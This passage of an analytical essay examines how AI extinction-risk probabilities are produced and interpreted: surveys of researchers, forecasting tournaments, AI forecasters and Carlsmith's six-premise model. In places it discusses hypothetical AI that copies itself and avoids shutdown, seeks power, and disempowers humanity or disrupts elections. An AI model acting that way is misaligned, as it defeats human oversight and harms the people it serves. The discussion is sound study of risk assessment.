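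Grace replies that most people decide whether to take part before they know the survey mentions extinction, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but the survey did not mention extinction until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Only 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, which limits how many could have been campaigners. AI Impacts also found that among respondents who had thought about this impact "a little" or "very little", the median answer was still 5%.

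Some of the known biases instead lower the survey's overall risk estimate. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher risk estimates.

These replies make it unlikely that a minority of activists produced the 5% median, but they can't show what the other 85% think. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve of the tens of thousands invited gave one, too few to generalize from, and two of those twelve objected to the effects they expected the research to have.

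In 2023, more than 1,100 published AI researchers, about 6% of everyone the survey reached, gave a probability of at least 10%. Even if every non-respondent would have answered zero, it would be false to say that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. Grace publishes the guesses partly to correct that belief. Grace's other reason is that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guess, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

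People who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. This is the best evidence against the activist theory, but it also suggests that much of the survey's result consists of first impressions. The category "very little" included people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject before, and the survey took about 15 minutes. Grace points out that the people who had thought more did not give lower numbers. That would be more reassuring if researchers took up the subject at random, but someone who finds the danger absurd is unlikely to spend months on it.

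Skill at building AI does not imply skill at forecasting its effects on the world. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the answers are so far apart that many of them must be wrong. They note that the average of many poor guesses can still be accurate. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that people share.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example of shared mistakes. The study put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. The models had probably absorbed the published polls in training, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Researchers are much less alike, but they too read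 the same arguments and the same headlines about earlier surveys.

### Asking people who know the subject

An obvious remedy is to ask people who have studied the danger. A February 2026 survey asked much the same question of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were due to attend a summit on existential security. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers to the general question in the latest wave of AI Impacts' survey were only about half as high, even though that question had no deadline, which should push answers up.

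The safety leaders have probably heard more of the arguments on both sides than the typical conference author. But most of them chose their careers because they thought the risk was high, so the survey can't separate what they learned from what they already believed. Those who chose to go public may also differ from those who didn't. The survey is a good guide to what people in AI safety believe, but not to the views of AI experts in general.

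In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field saw this as a reason to explain the concepts better. Unfamiliarity may well account for some of the lack of concern, but people also don't read much about dangers they have already dismissed. Researchers could test these explanations by teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of sceptics, then asking the whole group for their estimates.

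In a smaller survey, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg gave 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate. Averaging the numbers would leave out the third group, even though their answer is about the strength of the evidence, which Lohn wanted experts to report separately.

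A probability also doesn't show what an expert worries about most. Portfolio reports that in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. That is compatible with a median of 10%, since someone can think a disaster quite possible and still worry more about things that seem certain. The same pattern appears in AI Impacts' latest survey, where 83% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

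### Eighteen risks above 10%

The Delphi study by the MIT and Queensland researchers defines its outcome more fully than the AI Impacts surveys do, but it is harder to interpret. In the Delphi study, 18 of 24 risks reached a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of only 5% for the next hundred years, but they were estimating a much more extreme outcome, so the Delphi experts are not necessarily more pessimistic.

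The study's two thresholds for catastrophe, a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, are far apart. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe from AI without expecting AI to kill anyone.

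NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the five highest figures:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|
| AI acquiring dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons development | 21% |
| Concentration of power | 18% |
| An AI arms race | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

False information spread by AI could plausibly cost the world economy $100 billion in five years, but it is much less plausible that it could kill a million people. For concentration of power, neither threshold measures the main harm, which is that people lose their say in how they are governed. Each expert has to decide how much of this intangible harm is as bad as losing $100 billion, and two experts who expect the same future could decide differently.

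Researchers call such thresholds the anchors of a rating scale, because they fix what each level means. If the study had set the financial anchor at $10 trillion, the same experts with the same beliefs could have given much lower percentages. The published figures are not enough to work out how much lower.

The percentages are also averages across the panel, so a few high answers can raise them. If 80 out of 100 experts put a risk at 5% and the other 20 put it at 40%, the mean is 12%. That risk would be among those above 10%, although most of the experts put it at 5%.

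Comparisons within the study are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the same people used the same scale. The experts also estimated the risks assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic measures to reduce them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that five risks then stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. So the panel thought such measures would help, but not enough for these five. A government could use that finding to decide where it needs stronger measures, even if every percentage were double what it should be.

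### What to print with the number

A survey number measures what a particular group of people wrote when someone put a particular question to them. The latest AI Impacts result could be reported like this:

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. One in ten responded. About half of the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and a quarter gave 25% or more. These are personal judgements, and different wordings of the question have produced different answers.

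This takes longer to read than "AI researchers see an 18% chance of extinction", but it gives the event, the date, the group, the response and the spread.

An expert estimate of the probability of catastrophe still doesn't settle what anyone should do. When AI Impacts asked the same researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current speed. A campaigner who quotes their probability of catastrophe as an argument for slowing down should add that only about a third of them chose slower progress.

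## Forecasting tournaments and their track record

People who answer a survey about AI usually spend a few minutes on each question and never find out how accurate their answers were. Participants in a forecasting tournament answer many precisely worded questions, argue about them, revise their answers and earn rewards for accuracy. If a tournament could show who judges AI risk better, the public would have a reason to prefer one estimate of the chance of extinction to another.

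Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a bad fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-run events are a good guide to the long run. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers ran a tournament on existential risk designed to reduce these problems.

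### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI described two groups of participants who had different grounds for claiming to know about humanity's future. The 89 experts worked in fields relevant to existential risk, and the 80 superforecasters had good records on short-term questions. Over four stages, both groups made forecasts, debated them and revised them. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

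The outcomes of forecasts about 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages forecasters to consider what a well-informed person would conclude, but it also gives them a reason to stay close to conventional opinion.

The tournament's domain experts gave a median probability of about 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as large. Four months of shared work and rewards for persuasion hardly changed the gap. IDM's article on the Delphi study gave the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent", which leaves out the superforecasters' estimate.

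The forecasts depended as much on the event in question as on the group making them. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. But they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, so a headline could present either technology as the greater threat.

The "1 in X" experiment on college graduates also came from the tournament. FRI surveyed 912 graduates, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In the follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

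The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the format or the examples had the larger effect. People may have taken the examples as a hint about the expected range. They may take a request for a percentage as the opposite hint, since people mostly use percentages for things that could easily happen. An FRI staff member thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because the experts had settled views and the superforecasters had practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an eightfold effect would be as large as the whole gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

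### Two months of argument about AI

Perhaps the two groups failed to agree because they hadn't engaged properly with each other. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in July 2023 that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them while debating a dozen other questions. FRI had already run a relevant project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together.

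For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed with each other, so neither group's median represents the views of a profession.

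The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 167. The debate didn't cause all of this change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4. Lohn's paper on Belief and Plausibility gives the starting medians, as 0.25 and 0.001, while the project's abstract gives the final ones.

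Ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on a good deal. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

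The two groups disagreed more about what would happen next, and how fast. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%, much closer than the figures for 2100 alone would suggest. The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same government policy.

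Commenters on FRI's online summary disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments than people who expect history to continue. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough. This warning is reasonable, but it depends on treating survival as the default. The concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If so, the optimists need the longer argument.

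### Questions that could change people's minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and preferred those that would resolve by 2030. They illustrate the idea with a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and gives some other event a 20% chance. If the event happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, these average 1%:

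> 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

Her possible estimates after learning the answer have to average out to her present estimate. If she expected to end up at 2% on average, she should already be at 2%. A good crux is therefore likely to change her estimate a lot, but the average change she expects is zero.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place. This is partly because the two groups were waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems share human intentions, while the sceptics were looking for evidence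 of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimates. The researchers compared some of the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative.

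Questions that are nine times as informative as others can still provide little information. The best new question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, provided about 6% of the information that a superforecaster would get from learning whether extinction happens, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The study was also small, and its participants made quick guesses about very unlikely events.

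The runner-up question shows what it would take to persuade a superforecaster. The question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year, or stop 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Such evidence would arrive only after serious harm, but a speaker who names an event that would triple his estimate gives listeners something they can check, which a p(doom) alone doesn't do.

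### The expert panel of 2026

FRI now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%.

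The threshold of 50 deaths is low enough that one airliner crash caused by faulty AI would meet it, so the 62% is not a forecast of catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The 62% also reverses the common picture of a frightened public and calm experts.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Experts answered once assuming slow progress, with AI in 2030 only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

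| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

FRI's heading is "roughly 5x increase", which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. The ratio is largest for 2030 even though the added risk is smallest, so quoting only the ratio would make 2030 look the most alarming.

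Without assuming slow or rapid progress, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a one-in-four chance of rapid progress would produce almost exactly these figures. Progress could also fall between the two, and medians need not combine this way, but the forecasts with and without these assumptions are at least compatible.

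#### The gap between the panel and the Delphi study

The Delphi study's experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, while the panel's estimate for the same period was 0.3%. The two groups used different definitions of catastrophe. The panel's estimate was for roughly 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi experts counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports that they also counted civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms or civil rights. An expert could therefore expect several catastrophes under the Delphi definition and still think one under the panel's definition almost impossible.

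Definitions explain less of the difference if we compare the Delphi forecast with the panel's smaller event, which requires 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel's experts thought that if such an event occurs by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it will occur by 2031. Combined with the 62% forecast for 2050, this implies a probability of about 16% by 2031. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21% to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, with the same financial threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times higher.

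Some of this difference is still a matter of definition. The panel's question was about a single event, while the Delphi study could include harm that builds up gradually, such as unemployment or many separate cyberattacks. The answer format may also have mattered. The Delphi experts spread their probability across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no firm opinion who spread it evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%, close to the study's highest figures. The two groups may also simply disagree.

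#### Forecasts that will soon face a test

Narayanan advises this panel and considers it extremely valuable, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. That is compatible with his objection to extinction probabilities, because many of the panel's questions will have answers within a few years. For example, one question concerns the cybercrime losses recorded by the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

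Resolving a question can still be awkward. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released them, so the order didn't count as restricting an initial release. The precise wording made the question possible to settle, but it excluded an order that many readers would call a restriction.

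### Why rare-event forecasts are hard to score

If AI has not wiped us out by 2100, the eightfold difference between the domain experts' forecast of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would hardly affect anyone's average score. The experts' Brier score, or squared error, on this question would be 0.03², which is 0.0009, and the superforecasters' would be about 0.00001. The difference would be less than 0.001, on a scale where a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

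Many comparable questions would separate the two forecasts better. Imagine 100 independent dangers, to each of which one forecaster gives 3% and another gives 0.38%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by

> (0.9962 ÷ 0.97)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14

or about 14 to 1. A few events would quickly change the result:

| Events among the 100 | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38%, by 14 to 1 |
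| 1 | 0.38%, by about 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 3%, by about 4.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 3%, by about 37 to 1 |

Extinction forecasts can't be scored against a set of similar cases, because there is only one humanity, and if it dies out, nobody will be left to do the scoring. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have joked about giving low answers for this reason. Dividing the century into years doesn't help, because each year's risk would be much smaller. Surviving every year would still favour a 0.38% forecast over a 3% forecast by only 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

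Tournaments could include more questions by covering smaller disasters, but someone who forecasts cyberattacks well may still be wrong about AI systems that nobody has built. Like the Delphi study's 18 risks, the smaller disasters might also share a cause, such as how fast AI improves. If so, 100 questions on which no disaster occurred would provide little more evidence than one.

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for long-range questions to resolve, but it tests how well people predict other forecasters' answers, not how well they predict events. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on it also gave the lowest probabilities for AI risk. This may support the low figures, since skill at reciprocal scoring is correlated with accuracy on short-range questions. But someone who shares the majority's opinion will usually find it easier to predict. People who were strongly convinced of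 AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which doesn't show that their own forecasts were wrong.

### What the resolved questions show

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred. The first three rows cover standard tests for AI models.

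| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts evidently had a better idea of where AI was going, but how much better is uncertain. Multiplying the figures in each column would favour them by about 65 to 1 if the four outcomes were independent, but they weren't, since better language models improved all four results. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

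Expertise didn't help in the same way elsewhere. Both groups overestimated how fast green technology would improve, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant was much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

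None of this shows whose extinction estimate is better. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Forecasters with good records also don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, though a takeover is a broader event than extinction.

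The record gives the superforecasters a reason to reconsider. In 2022 they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but they more than quadrupled that estimate, to at least 1.5%, when they assumed that AI would reach human-level or economically transformative abilities by 2070. If recent progress has persuaded them that it will, their own reasoning supports the higher estimate, which is still only about half of the experts' 3%. In the adversarial collaboration, too, the two groups agreed about when powerful AI would arrive, but their estimates of the danger still differed 167-fold.

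In a survey by the group AI Digest, people predicted what AI would achieve during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents as fairly junior, with short timelines and high estimates of catastrophic risk. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. So people who worry about catastrophe can be good at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. That counts in their favour, but one year of results from self-selected respondents is little evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2100 are.

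More evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### AI systems as forecasters

FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, collects forecasts from a group of leading AI models to supplement those from people. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

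Tim Harford reported some early results in a Financial Times column. The models' estimated chance of AI killing about a billion people was less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause was 8.5% by 2050.

AIRO also forecasts much smaller losses, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford considers this an advantage, because people can observe such losses and may learn from them about larger ones. If AI began to cause accidents of various sizes, researchers could see how quickly their frequency falls as the death toll rises, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. That would work best for disasters that are larger versions of the same accident. An AI that deliberately takes control is not a larger version of a software failure at a power station, so we might learn nothing about it from a good record on small losses.

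The models' figures for 2030 and 2050 roughly match the human panel's, but this is weak confirmation because a model that searches the web can find the panel's forecasts.

Sources also disagree about how good the models are at forecasting in general. Astral Codex Ten claims that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Another of the blog's posts, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports a start-up founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May. FRI says only that the best models approach superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, the questions in that test come from prediction markets and from databases of things like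 conflicts and share prices. They are therefore very different from a question about extinction.

AI models are particularly weak at conditional questions. AIRO asks its models how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. FRI's researchers expected the models to improve gradually at conditional questions but thought they were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

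Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a government what effect a policy would have. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, voters might choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a Democratic victory could be a sign of a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, rapid AI progress may coincide with weak regulation or an international arms race, so the human panel's fivefold difference doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. FRI is studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

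Long-range accuracy is harder to test because checking a 50-year forecast means waiting 50 years. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it tested human forecasters.

The models also seem to share the human forecasters' trouble with AI itself. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists among a series of underestimates. The models could still be well calibrated, since a 5% event should happen one time in 20 and several underestimates may all reflect one mistake about the speed of progress. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't fix the problem, because, according to FRI's researchers, the model then raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out what would follow.

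## Risks calculated from models

A forecaster can give a 3% chance of extinction without showing where the figure came from. With a risk model, readers can see the estimates behind the result, but the model usually multiplies those estimates together, which also multiplies their errors.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can't control. He broke the estimate into six premises and gave each a credence. The last two columns of the table show each credence ten percentage points lower and ten points higher, with a maximum of 100%.

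| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
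| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Each figure assumes that all the premises above it are true. The 40% for the fifth premise is therefore not Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity. It is his probability that AI will do so after it has already caused more damage than six Hurricane Katrinas. His overall estimate is the product:

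> 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Few people could say whether 40% or 50% is the better figure for the third premise, but differences of that size in every premise change the result nearly eightfold. Carlsmith's own low and high values produced results of about 1% and 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new figures for the premises, but raising the two 40% credences to 57% would be enough to bring the result above 10%.

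The chain is still more informative than a bare 5%. The probabilities Carlsmith gives for the first four premises multiply to 13.5%, which implies about a one-in-seven chance that all four will turn out to be true, including the trillion dollars of damage. If they did, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 38%, based on the same figures.

### Too many steps or too few

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each added step tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%.

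In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, Silver got this figure by listing six stages and giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. One upset can't refute a 2% forecast, but Silver later acknowledged that his figure was far too low. In titotal's view, the most likely mistake was ignoring how the stages were connected.

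Suppose half of all outsider candidates have loyal supporters and a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and the other half have a 10% chance. Before the contest, nobody knows which kind a candidate is, so his chance of surviving any one stage is 50%. But if he survives the first, he probably has loyal supporters, and his chance of surviving the second is 82%. His chance of surviving all six stages is 27%, whereas multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

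The same mistake could affect Carlsmith's estimate. To judge the fifth premise, he had to imagine a world where AI companies had already ignored or missed enough warnings to allow a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world would have learned a lot about how hard AI is to control and how badly governments respond. Someone who doesn't fully imagine this will give the premise too low a probability.

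Carlsmith anticipated the objection that multiplying steps may bias the estimate. He rewrote the argument with three premises, then again in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 5% each time. He admitted that this probably did little to remove the bias, because he was used to his original premises. He argued more convincingly that a possible bias doesn't show that a direct guess would be more accurate, and that some events do require many things to happen.

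*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a competition essay by Alex Bates, provides some evidence of how much splitting the event into steps lowers the estimate. Bates asked 42 people, mostly from online communities concerned with AI, to estimate both six steps adapted from Carlsmith's and the overall risk, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%, and the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Splitting the event therefore lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter, which is small compared with the differences between people. The effect might have been larger if different people had answered the two kinds of question, since anyone who answered both could try to make them agree.

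A model can also omit a route to catastrophe, which makes its result too low. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound partly because someone might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without the strong incentives his second premise requires. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. If a model omits a necessary step, its result will be too high, and such an omission is easy to miss in an argument with only two or three premises. Carlsmith also suspected that detailed visions of the future, including his own, usually turn out wrong in ways nobody had discussed.

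The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance, the combined chance of disaster is 65%. People may choose 10% because a much lower figure seems arrogant. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because he thinks 1% would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

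Reluctance to give extreme probabilities therefore lowers the calculated risk when every step has to happen and raises it when any one route is enough. Because the number of steps doesn't show which error a model contains, a reader has to check whether each step is necessary, whether its probability takes the earlier steps into account, and whether there are other routes.

### Which average to use

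The arithmetic and geometric means of two risk estimates are both correct calculations, but they measure different things. If one model gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.1%, the arithmetic mean (half the sum) is about 5%, and the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1%.

Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 drums of a kind that leaks 10% of the time and 1,000 of a kind that leaks 0.1% of the time. About 101 of the 2,000 will leak, so a drum chosen at random has about a 5% chance of leaking, which is the arithmetic mean of the two rates. An insurer who charged for a 1% risk, the geometric mean, would lose money on average. The arithmetic mean is also the right way to combine the estimates of two models of AI risk if each has an even chance of being the true one.

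The geometric mean is instead suited to finding a central value among several people's opinions about the same event. It treats an estimate that is ten times too high and one that is ten times too low as equally large errors, and it resembles the logarithmic pooling that Lohn recommended for experts who share their evidence. But it is very sensitive to low values. If the second model gave one in 10 million instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, while the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is similarly sensitive to high values, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

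Bates's headline figure for the risk, 1.6%, depends on how he averaged his simulated forecasts. He used his survey to generate many forecasts, each with its own values for the six steps. These values are multiplied together, so one low value makes the whole forecast low. About a third of the forecasts were therefore below 1%, while 7.6% were above 35%. He got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is 9.65%, about six times as high.

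Bates described the simulated forecasts as worlds we might be living in, and concluded that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. Critics replied that if the forecasts are possible worlds, the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, for the same reason as with the drums. Bates answered that there was a reasonable case for either average and that the spread of the results mattered more than both. The critics have the better argument for anyone who has to place a bet or set a budget. Bates still took 1.6% seriously, writing that he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that chance of killing him.

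The spread is useful if research could show which world we are in, and Bates recommended studying whether AI will be easy to align with human intentions. But "we probably live in a low-risk world" can sound more reassuring than it should. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 99.1%, the statement is true, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%.

### From small disasters to large ones

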